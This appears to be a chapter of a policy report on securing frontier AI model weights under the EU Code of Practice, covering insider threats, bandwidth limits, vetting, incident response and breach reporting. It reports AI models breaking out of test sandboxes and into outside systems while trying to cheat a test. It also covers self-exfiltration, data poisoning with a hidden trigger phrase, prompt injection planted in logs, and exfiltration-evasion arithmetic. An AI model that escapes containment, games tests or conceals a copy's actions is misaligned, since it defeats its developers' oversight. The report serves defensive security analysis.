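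Reducing access takes a lot of work in a company that has grown quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide push that began in April and took priority over research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but hasn't said how many remain. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers use a confidential annex for regulators to report roughly how many people have each level of access, since a public list of defences would also help a malicious insider.

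The Code requires developers to check, at least every six months, who has access to the weights. A researcher who changes teams the day after a check could keep access for half a year. It is safer to let every permission expire after, say, 30 days unless someone renews it, and to use the six-monthly check to find permissions that should have expired but didn't.

Approval by two people is the most direct defence against a single dishonest employee, but Appendices 4.2 to 4.4 don't mention it. RAND includes it in SL3, and Delaney and colleagues want developers to report whether they use it for sensitive operations. Carlucci and colleagues list it among the controls they assume for a typical frontier developer, but their list mixes published practices with modelling assumptions, so it doesn't show how common the control is.

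In a sound procedure for copying weights, an engineer could request a copy of a named checkpoint for a named destination. Someone from another team would see those details and approve the request with their own hardware key. The system would then make the copy itself, without giving the engineer the files or the decryption key, and record both people's names in the register.

Two-person approval fails if the second person stops reading the requests, which is likely when forty arrive every day. It also fails if one administrator can change the approval system alone, or if an engineer can alter the software that loads the weights without a second person's review. An attacker who has taken over both people's laptops can both make a request and approve it. An AI agent shouldn't count as either of the two people.

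### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Model weights are unusual among secrets because they are so large. A password or a chip design fits in a single email, but a trillion-parameter model can take up a terabyte, so a limit on outgoing data can make stealing it very slow. A thief could halve the amount of data by first shrinking the model to half a byte per parameter.

| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | 0.5 terabytes |
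|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days |

A limit on outbound bandwidth slows the theft of model weights, which gives the security team more time to notice it. A thief who starts on Friday evening would finish before midnight at one gigabit per second, but would need until the end of the following week at ten megabits per second. The limit doesn't stop the theft, so it helps only if somebody is monitoring outbound traffic.

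Compression shortens the time a thief needs to copy the weights out. Lossless compression saves little, because weights look almost like random numbers. But a thief can round them to fewer digits, as developers do to make models cheaper to run. The copy will be slightly worse than the original, but good enough for most thieves. A developer should therefore base its limits on outgoing data on the smallest version that would still be worth stealing.

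A patient thief can also stay under the limit. If alarms go off only when traffic exceeds ten megabits a second, a thief sending one megabit a second can copy the whole model in three months without triggering them. The developer needs a cap on the total volume that each machine and account sends over weeks, as well as a speed limit. It also has to count traffic across all routes together, because twenty connections limited to ten megabits a second each can carry a terabyte in 11 hours.

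Servers that answer customers are the hardest case because they have to send data out. Suppose a cluster produces a million tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at about four bytes each. Its legitimate output is 32 megabits a second, enough to carry a terabyte in less than three days. An intruder who can disguise weights as answers could send them out among the real ones. The developer can make this harder by rerunning a random sample of requests on a separate machine and checking that the model could have produced the answers.

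Every developer needs a fast route for launching new models, because sending one to ten data centres one after another at ten megabits a second would take three months. Thieves will look for that route, so it should carry only encrypted files, connect only to destinations in the register and open only after two people approve. Engineers sometimes ask for a general exemption because a launch is late. The security team should refuse, or at least make the exemption expire within hours.

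The limit also has to be placed close to the weights. If a server holding the weights can send data at full speed to an ordinary office server that has no limit, a thief can copy the weights there first and then send them out.

### The engineer who took Google's plans

The best-documented insider theft at a leading AI developer did not include model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and US permanent resident, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account and continued for almost a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. A later indictment put the total at more than 1,000 files, which described Google's AI chips, networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

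While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports prosecutors' claims that he told Google about neither and had an intern use his badge to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China.

A jury convicted former Google engineer Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). On August 20, the judge threw out part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), acquitting Ding of economic espionage because the evidence didn't show that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The judge found that nothing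 at trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

The convictions for stealing trade secrets stood. On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The prison term exceeded the standard range, which the judge gave as zero to six months, but it was still short for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". A developer can't rely on criminal law to deter someone who expects to build a company on stolen trade secrets.

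The case also shows that limiting outbound data rates, which helps protect weights, does little to protect documents. If Ding's 1,000 files averaged a megabyte each, they totalled about a gigabyte, which could be copied out in 13 minutes at ten megabits per second. Documents need other controls, such as blocking personal cloud accounts on work laptops. Google might also have noticed that Ding's badge was being used in California while he was travelling in China. A background check in 2019 could hardly have revealed the theft, since it began three years later.

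### What a background check finds

The Code lists background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights, or who have access to the systems that manage that access. Besides the researchers who train models, this covers whoever runs the login service and probably some of the cloud company's technicians.

Commercial background checks typically cover criminal records and past employment. Government security clearances also examine finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and sometimes include a polygraph test. Gekker and colleagues argue that commercial checks can't find people who are open to blackmail or in contact with a foreign intelligence service, and they want governments to help developers with vetting. Delaney and colleagues warn that even world-class vetting can't eliminate the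 risk from foreign agents.

An impostor can pass an ordinary background check by stealing the identity of someone with a clean record. North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs using stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Some have used "laptop farms", places in the United States where an accomplice keeps their work laptops switched on. KnowBe4, a security training company, hired such an impostor in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. It caught him because his new laptop began loading malware almost as soon as it arrived.

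A developer can keep out most impostors by meeting new employees in person. Someone should compare the employee's face with an original identity document and with a recording or picture from the interview, then hand over the laptop and hardware keys. For a contractor in another city, a trusted office or notary can do this. The meeting takes a day's travel, which is a small burden for a job with access to weights.

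Checks also go out of date. Gekker and colleagues recommend repeating them periodically and whenever a person's access changes significantly. Appendix 4.5 of the Code adds periodic tests of staff integrity.

The Code's other measure for people is training employees to recognise and report insider threats. This is cheap, but there is little evidence on how well it works. The training should at least cover concrete situations. For example, an intern who knows that using a colleague's badge is a serious matter may refuse if asked to do it, or tell someone. Staff also need a confidential way to report that someone is putting pressure on them, perhaps through relatives abroad, and reason to believe that using it won't end their careers.

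### Vetting and fairness

The burden of deeper vetting falls mostly on innocent people. Suppose 2,000 employees have sensitive access and two of them work for a foreign service. A vetting process that catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag one or two spies and about 100 honest employees. These numbers are invented, but spies are rare at any developer, so most of the people a broad check flags will have done nothing wrong. A flag can therefore justify a closer look but not a dismissal.

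The law also limits background checks on staff. In the EU, data protection rules allow employers to process criminal records only under official control or where the law specifically authorises it, and regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to intrusive checks by their employer. American law generally forbids discrimination by national origin and, for many workers, by citizenship, with exceptions for some government work. A signatory that can't lawfully run a check in one country can substitute another measure under the Code, such as giving staff there only hardened access to the weights.

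Some people in the industry would go further and keep Chinese nationals away from sensitive work. They argue that China's government wants American AI technology and can put pressure on its citizens and their families. That pressure is real, but a rule based on nationality would probably break the law. It would also exclude many good researchers, because a large share of the world's best AI researchers come from China, and nearly all of them are honest. Nor would it stop a foreign service from recruiting an American with debts. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022, after critics said it treated people of Chinese origin as suspects.

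Checks should be tied to the job, so everyone who can copy weights should go through the same process regardless of nationality. It should cover directly relevant matters, such as undisclosed outside companies. Those vetted should be able to see and contest the result, and their managers shouldn't see the details. A developer that has reduced non-hardened access to thirty people can vet them carefully, but one that gives it to 2,000 will be tempted to vet them cheaply and crudely.

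Monitoring staff can also deter people from reporting safety problems. According to the Code's recitals, its measure on risk culture doesn't affect the EU's whistleblower rules. An insider programme shouldn't interfere with those rules either, and the people who run it shouldn't try to find out who spoke to a regulator.

### Models as insiders

Appendix 4.4 counts models among the possible insiders. It covers sabotage and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. Models now write code, run experiments and restart jobs inside the companies that train them, often with the permissions of the engineer who started them, so the concern is more immediate than it could seem when the Commission published the Code in July 2025.

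The listed measure against self-exfiltration is a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine, where the model's commands run. The sandbox holds only the files for the task, and the weights are normally stored on other machines. To copy itself out, the model would need one route from the sandbox to the weights and another to the outside world. Developers should block both, because either block may fail.

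Denying a model access to weights is straightforward when the model is taking a test. It is much harder when the model is a research agent that manages training runs, because the agent needs some access to checkpoints. Such an agent should work through a hardened interface, like a human researcher, so that it can request a restart from a given checkpoint without being able to read the file.

In July 2026, both leading American developers found that isolation had failed during tests of their models' hacking ability. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models exploited previously unknown flaws to reach the internet through that service. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained administrator access to one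 of OpenAI's research clusters, mainly in an attempt to cheat on the test.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models didn't need to escape the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the environment, had left the internet connection open. The models had been told they had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) draws the same contrast between the two companies' incidents. Anthropic found no case in which Claude had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape.

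Six failures in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. Even at that rate, a developer that carries out a million such runs should expect about 43 failures. Isolation has to hold in every run, and a wrong setting can defeat it as completely as an unknown flaw can.

Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access, to keep login keys outside the sandbox, and to let the model try to break out under close supervision before the real test starts. Anthropic also reviewed its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through its own sandbox software, but it did find various misconfigurations that models had exploited. OpenAI is tightening access to weights and rebuilding its networks so that one compromised program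 or service can't provide access to the internet or to other internal systems.

Like the limits on outgoing data and two-person approval, these remedies follow the principle that a single failure shouldn't be enough to let model weights escape or be stolen. After July 2026, a signatory with only one barrier between its models and the internet would find it hard to argue that it has reduced the risk of self-exfiltration as the Code requires.

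### Tampered training data

An insider, whether a person or an AI model, can also sabotage a model without stealing it. Delaney and colleagues list several things an insider could tamper with, including the text a model learns from, the practice tasks used to reward it, the tests used to evaluate it and the training code. A saboteur could give the next model a hidden flaw that appears only in certain situations.

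In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase. The number was about the same for a model with 600 million parameters as for one with 13 billion, although the larger one was trained on far more clean text. The effect was harmless and the models were fairly small, and nobody has shown publicly that 250 documents would be enough for subtler sabotage in frontier models.

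The Code lists checking training data for signs of tampering. Changes made after approval are easy to detect. The developer records a hash of every approved file, and the training system rejects any file that no longer matches. The developer should also record where each file came from, including any model that wrote it, so that the team can remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad.

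Hashes don't help if the data was bad when someone approved it. To catch bad data, developers search for odd repeated phrases, train small models on samples to see how they behave, and have people or other models review the practice tasks. Anthropic's experience suggests that such reviews can miss a lot. In the spring of 2026, it froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them, for problems ranging from wrong settings to rewards that a model could earn by cheating. These were presumably honest mistakes, but human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. A saboteur's task would look much like an honest mistake, and a reviewer with hundreds of warnings to clear might dismiss it too. Requiring a second person to confirm each dismissal would slow the work down, but it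 would prevent the person who planted a task from clearing it alone.

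## Detecting, containing and reporting a breach

Any of the defences described so far could fail. Over a year, a determined phisher will probably fool someone, and attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists. Appendix 4.5 of the Code therefore requires signatories to detect and respond to intruders as well as keep them out.

Under the European Commission's text, signatories install endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, an intrusion detection system (IDS) or both "on all networks and devices". They also have a security team that monitors the alerts and handles response and recovery, and they give outsiders a secure channel for reporting security problems.

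EDR records what programs do on one machine and can disconnect that machine from the network, while an IDS monitors the traffic between machines. The Code lets a signatory choose between them, but most developers need both, because an IDS can't monitor a laptop in a hotel and EDR won't run on a printer or on many routers. Engineers may want to keep EDR off training servers because it uses processor time and a faulty update can crash a machine. An IDS could cover those servers instead, but using neither would be hard to defend, since this measure isn't qualified by the words "as appropriate".

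### A stolen login, minute by minute

In this imagined case, a researcher at a frontier developer uses a work laptop one Thursday evening to run a "coding test" sent by a fake recruiter. The test contains a program that steals the laptop's cloud session token. By 19:44 the thief is using the token from another country.

By then, the EDR software has recorded that Python started a second program from a temporary folder. That program read the file where the cloud tools keep their tokens, connected to a server whose domain is nine days old, and set itself to run whenever the laptop starts. Each record includes the time, the user and a hash of the program. The laptop immediately sends the records to a central store, because an intruder with administrator rights can delete anything stored on the laptop.

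Researchers' laptops start unusual programs all day, but the other three events are rarer, and it is hard to find an innocent explanation for all four happening within two minutes. The alert system combines them into one case and puts it at the top of the queue, partly because this researcher can reach a cluster with unreleased checkpoints. An analyst opens the case at 19:46.

AI coding agents make this ranking harder, because they also start programs, read files and contact servers. A rule that exempts everything an approved agent does will miss an intruder who takes the agent over. Elastic, which sells EDR software, recommends alerts based on outcomes, such as access to credential files or a connection to an unusual destination.

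At 19:52 the analyst isolates the laptop, so that it can communicate only with the security team's console. That alone achieves little because the thief already has the token, so the analyst also ends all the researcher's sessions, disables the account and revokes every access key the laptop could read. Changing the password might not have been enough, because a stolen token can keep working afterwards.

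When an intruder gets near model weights, the response team should close the routes to the weights first, because waiting is too risky when they could be stolen within hours. The team can then decide whether to keep watching the intruder in the rest of the network. Some responders prefer to watch quietly for a few days so that they can find every foothold before they act.

Before anyone restarts the laptop, the team copies the memory and then the disk, computes a hash of each copy to show later that nobody has altered it, and writes down who has handled the machine. It also stops the automatic deletion of old logs. The team wipes the laptop and reinstalls everything only after completing these steps.

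### Did the weights leave?

Storage logs record which account read which checkpoint, and the key service's logs record whether anyone asked to decrypt it. Network records show how much data went to each address, even when the data is encrypted.

In the imagined case, the storage logs show that the thief's session read an entire one-terabyte checkpoint. The thief may only have copied it to another of the developer's servers, since a read of that size takes 80 seconds inside a data centre at 100 gigabits a second. If the developer limits outgoing data to one gigabit a second, at most 60 gigabytes, or 6% of the checkpoint, could have left in the eight minutes before the cut-off. That maximum holds even if some network records are missing, provided the limit covers every route out. The team still has to find and delete any internal copy before the thief returns another way.

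The team also has to check whether the intrusion began that evening. It searches the logs of every other machine for the same program and server, as far back as the logs go. If the developer keeps logs for only 30 days, it can't rule out a slow theft spread over three months. Keeping them for a year is a sensible minimum.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether an intruder took model weights. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that nothing was taken. A developer that announces "no evidence" of theft should therefore say which logs it checked and what period they cover.

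### Five hundred false alarms a day

The analyst in this case opened the alert within minutes, which is optimistic. A developer with 10,000 machines that each record 5,000 events a day collects 50 million events daily. If its detection rules wrongly flag one event in 100,000, they raise 500 false alarms a day. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 125 hours, or a full day's work for 16 analysts, every day including weekends.

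If there is one real intrusion a month and it sets off five alerts among 15,000 false ones, an analyst who closed every alert without reading it would be right 99.97% of the time.

Grouping alerts by machine helps a great deal. If the 500 false alarms were spread randomly across machines, only about a dozen pairs a day would share a machine, so a laptop with five alerts would stand out. In practice, false alarms cluster on engineers' laptops, which makes the method less effective. It also misses an intruder who sets off only one alert.

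Language models can help detect and investigate breaches. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses them with exposing the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models. The system sorted Hugging Face's security data and connected signals that together pointed to an intrusion. Analysis agents then reviewed more than 17,000 recorded actions, rebuilt the timeline and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

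The disclosure describes one success but gives no false-alarm rate, so it does not establish how reliable the detection is. The intruder had also spread through several clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that people had responded too slowly.

The commercial models that Hugging Face first tried for the analysis refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator's attack code from an attacker's. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, and ran it on its own servers, so it also didn't have to send the stolen credentials to another company. A frontier developer has its own models, but it should decide before an incident which version its investigators may use. That version should differ from any model that could be the intruder, since a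 model may overlook or conceal what a copy of itself has done. Intruders can also write instructions into file names or logs to manipulate the AI that reads them, so the model that sorts alerts shouldn't be able to delete records or switch off detection rules.

### When outsiders notice first

OpenAI's monitoring was slower than that of the victim, Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

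The Code's reporting channel is partly for such victims. It needs an address that outsiders can find, a way to send encrypted files, and someone who reads the messages even at weekends and can alert the response team at any hour. A promise not to sue people who report in good faith also helps, because researchers who fear a lawsuit may not report what they find.

### Whom the developer must tell, and when

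Under Commitment 9 of the Code, a signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of becoming aware, or reasonably suspecting, that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code gives "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as an example, and the brackets indicate that this covers both theft by people and escape by the model.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the response. The signatory can mark what it doesn't know yet. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. Under the Code's recitals, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents even if they haven't signed the Code. The Commission published a form for these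 reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

California and New York require much less in the case of theft. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), treats unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer then has 15 days from discovery to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act sets the same condition but allows only 72 hours from when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe an incident has occurred, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein.

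The table follows a hypothetical theft of a model large enough for both state laws to cover. The theft happens in 2027, when the RAISE Act is in force.

| Date | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The security team cuts off an intruder | Nothing yet |
| March 3, 10:00 | Network records show that a whole checkpoint left | The Code's five days begin; no state duty |
| March 8 | | Code: initial report due |
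| April 5 | | Code: first update due, then at least every four weeks |
| April 20, 10:00 | Police link the stolen model to an attack on a hospital in which a patient died | New deadlines begin under all three |
| April 21, 10:00 | | Both states: deadline to warn a suitable authority, if more lives are in imminent danger |
| April 23, 10:00 | | RAISE: report due |
| April 30 | | Code: report on the death due |
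| May 5 | | SB 53: report due |
| June 1 | The developer considers the incident resolved | The Code's 60 days begin |
| July 31 | | Code: final report due |

For 48 days, the developer knows that someone has stolen its model but has no duty under either state law to report the theft. Read literally, the 24-hour rule doesn't require a report during that time either, because it applies when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a theft becomes a critical safety incident only once someone has been hurt.

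Both states also count a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. California makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. Under California's law, a developer could therefore have to report a model that exfiltrated itself through deception, but not a person's theft of the same files if it led to no injuries.

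The resolution date in the table is also optimistic. A stolen copy may circulate for years, and a strict AI Office could argue that the incident remains unresolved throughout that time and that the developer owes an update every four weeks. Developers should agree with the office at an early stage on what counts as resolution.

Other laws may require earlier reports. If the intruder took personal data, EU data protection law generally allows 72 hours to notify the regulator. A company listed in the United States normally has four business days to disclose a cyber incident once it judges the incident material.

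Neither the Code nor the two state laws require the developer to tell the public about a theft. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that California accepts reports confidentially through a portal that members of the public can also use. The state exempts these reports from public-records requests. California's first annual summary, with anonymised and combined figures, is due from January 1, 2027, and New York's from January 2028.

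### What developers have disclosed

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times story. OpenAI's executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They didn't tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024).

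Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI didn't inform the FBI of the breach and that nobody thought the hacker had links to a foreign government. The breach led one employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, to write to the board about the company's security. The public learned of the breach in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff did.

Today's rules probably wouldn't have led to the breach being disclosed any sooner. The hacker took no weights and injured nobody, so neither state law would apply. It is also doubtful that the Code would apply, because it covers breaches that a model's involvement led to, and this was a theft of conversations about a model.

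In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had reached the company's internal data and messages. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. After several days of attacking Anthropic's own software without success, it turned to business programs that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents got in through these programs in under 12 hours. Cathedral could read salaries, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about unreleased models, but Anthropic says Cathedral didn't reach source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

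РБК-Україна's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* reports that Anthropic's monitoring had caught some of this activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. That is much faster than in many breaches, but Cathedral had already reached the messages. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic complained that Cathedral had broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. If Anthropic is right, its own logs hadn't shown everything Cathedral did.

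In both cases the intruders could read staff chat. If a response team plans its next steps on the company's Slack, an intruder may be able to read them. The team therefore needs a separate communication system, set up in advance, and a list of phone numbers on paper.

OpenAI moved faster in May 2026, after malicious TanStack packages infected two employees' devices. The attack began on May 11, and the company published an advisory within days, according to CyberInsider. Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to TanStack supply chain cyber attack* reports that the company isolated the affected systems, ended sessions, replaced credentials and restricted some of the processes that release its software. OpenAI admitted that the two devices hadn't yet received new protections it was introducing in stages. The company had to disclose the attack quickly partly because Mac users needed to update their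 apps before the old certificates stopped working.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by independent experts, found that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, but this is true only of leading general-purpose models. In October 2022, NovelAI, a small company, confirmed that intruders had broken into its code repositories, and its image-generating models were soon circulating online. Two later leaks were breaches of trust rather than break-ins. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023 after the company had shared it with selected researchers, and in 2024 Mistral said that a customer's employee had leaked a model.

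The finding still appears to hold for frontier models as of early December 2026. Diario de Cuyo's *Ciberataque a Anthropic* lists two other recent cases besides Cathedral's. In July, researchers from Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's internal systems through its developer community. In October, news emerged that the FBI was investigating an engineer accused of recording confidential OpenAI meetings with a hidden device. Neither case involved stolen weights. Nobody has reported that the outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview in April copied the model.

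The lack of reports is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may notice nothing. A state that steals a model has strong reasons to keep quiet, and a developer that discovers the theft may have no duty to disclose it publicly. KQED points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, but this may reflect how candid developers are more than how secure they are.

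The lack of publicly reported thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. As a hypothetical example, if a developer has a 30% chance of detecting a theft, and half of detected thefts become public, the public hears of 15% of thefts. Someone who initially put the chance of a past theft at 20% should lower it only to about 18% after hearing of none.

### Once the weights are out

A developer can't take back a stolen copy of its model. When LLaMA leaked, Meta had some download links removed, but people kept sharing the files. Takedown requests may be worth sending because they can slow the spread for a few days, but they don't stop a thief who keeps the copy private from using it.

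A theft of encrypted files can still be contained as long as the key stays secret, so the team should check the key service first. Encrypting the remaining copies with a new key doesn't protect the stolen copy, which the old key still opens. The developer therefore has to destroy every copy of the old key after re-encrypting its own files.

If the thief can read the weights, the developer still knows better than anyone what the model can do. If the model is good at hacking, the developer can use its own copy to look for flaws the thief is likely to find in widely used software, and report them to the software's makers before the thief can exploit them. If the model could help build biological weapons, the developer can warn governments and the companies that make DNA to order. It should also tell other frontier developers how the thief got in, because the same method may work on them. The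 experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance among all AI security priorities, and incident response plans third in cost-effectiveness.

The developer can also look for the stolen model in use. If each data centre's copy of the weights has its own tiny, harmless changes, a recovered file will show which data centre it was stolen from. If the thief offers the model as a service, the developer may be able to recognise it by its unusual answers to secret test questions. Further training can make both kinds of mark harder to detect. Finding the model can support a prosecution or sanctions and gives cloud companies a reason to stop renting chips to whoever is running it, but it won't get the model back.

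## Testing whether the defences work

Appendix 4.5 of the Code requires signatories to obtain assurance that their security meets their Security Goal. An assessor needs to establish whether each measure is documented, is running everywhere it should, and would stop the attacker named in the goal.

Suppose a developer's goal includes stopping criminal gangs, and its policy requires a hardware key for every login. The policy is signed and up to date, and the login service shows keys on all 6,000 accounts, with text-message codes switched off. A tester then phones the help desk, posing as a researcher who is speaking at a conference that day, and says a thief took the bag containing both keys. The agent registers a new key and the tester logs in. The measure is in place on every account, but a gang could get around it by phoning the help desk.

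Official assessments often focus on paperwork and coverage. CISA's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Metrics Evaluation Guide* (2025) grades US federal agencies on a scale that runs from "ad hoc" through written policies and consistent implementation to measured improvement. It suggests penetration tests and red-team results only as additional evidence for some metrics. Gekker and colleagues want audits of AI developers to test what is actually running. They also call for studies of whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents, which matters because a consistent scoring system can still measure the wrong thing.

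### Outside reviews

Appendix 4.5 calls for monitoring, incident response, a reporting channel and four kinds of check on the defences, the first of which is regular independent security reviews.

In a review, outsiders read designs, settings and logs, interview staff and usually try some attacks. The reviewers may come from a security company or a government. NIST's *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026) has procedures they could use, though it was written for contractors that hold sensitive government information. RAND's SL2, the level meant to stop lone professional hackers, requires an accredited third party to review the system and try to break in before the developer considers it secure.

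A good review finds problems that insiders no longer notice, such as a temporary exception that has lasted three years. But the developer normally chooses the reviewers, pays them and decides which systems they see. It can leave out the research cluster on the grounds that it isn't a production system, even though it stores unreleased weights. An assessor should therefore read the contract before the report, to see what the review covered. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient one.

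### Red-teaming

Appendix 4.5 uses "red-teaming" to mean attacks on the developer's network and buildings. In AI, the term often means trying to make a model misbehave, but a developer can't meet this objective with a report on how its chatbot handles dangerous questions.

For an exercise at SL3, RAND says the outside team should be able to imitate the relevant attacker and have enough money for complicated attacks. The team should see the system's design and code, and receive an employee's login so that it can test insider threats. RAND also wants the developer to have two independent layers of security. The testers attack each layer separately, and the system fails the exercise if either layer fails.

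A successful attack proves that a route exists, but a failed one proves much less, especially if the developer banned phone calls, excluded live systems, warned the people on duty or allowed only a week. A report that the testers did not reach the weights could describe a test with any of these restrictions.

One of RAND's SL4 tests, "blue-dye testing", is harder to manipulate because it runs continuously. A program inside the protected system keeps trying to copy itself and contact a server on the internet. A simple version would probably have found the open internet connection in Anthropic's 2026 tests.

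### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they find and report. It brings in many people who search in different ways, which a single red team can't do. The Code asks for "competitive" programmes covering public-facing systems, so they don't test whether an engineer can leave the building with a drive.

The most important choice in a bug bounty is which systems it covers. Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic through business programs, so a bounty limited to the company's own software might have missed this route and produced a reassuring result.

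A developer can also keep the number of reports low by paying little, rejecting valid findings as duplicates or taking months to answer. An assessor should ask which systems are excluded, how much the developer typically pays and how long it takes to fix flaws, and should ask to see the rejected reports. *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, by Booth and Woolslayer of HackerOne, says the company urged the Code's drafters to include bug bounties and red-teaming. Bounties do find flaws, but HackerOne sells both services, which is a reason to want evidence beyond its own word.

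### Testing people's integrity

The Code calls for "periodic personnel integrity testing" without defining it. The term could cover questionnaires, interviews or staged approaches. Staged approaches are the most useful for checking whether defences work, because they test specific safeguards. A tester might ask an employee to lend a badge, or ask the second approver to authorise an unexplained copy of a checkpoint.

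These tests show whether ordinary employees refuse and report such requests. They are unlikely to catch a committed spy, who may well report the request in order to look loyal. RAND includes occasional integrity testing only at SL4, and says that its predictive reliability is unclear but that some forms have deterred misconduct. Even so, this is the only one of the four checks that the Code requires without any qualifier.

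Managers can get perfect results by making the simulated approach obvious or telling staff which week to expect it. They can also do harm by exploiting an employee's debts or targeting people who have complained about safety. The security team should write the scenarios in advance, choose participants at random from everyone with the relevant access, and report results by team. A developer will also need legal advice, since employment and privacy laws limit how it can test staff.

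### How much choice the Code leaves

Under the European Commission's text, signatories need outside validation only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". Each signatory makes the first judgement about whether these conditions apply.

There are decent reasons for this latitude. The largest developers employ better security engineers than many consultancies, and a weak review can create false confidence. Giving outsiders deep access also gives attackers another way in, and the outsiders' report can show attackers where the weaknesses are. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* therefore calls for common rules to protect models from theft and manipulation during outside testing. Testing partners can also cause accidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million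 transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases occurred in evaluations built by the same partner. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

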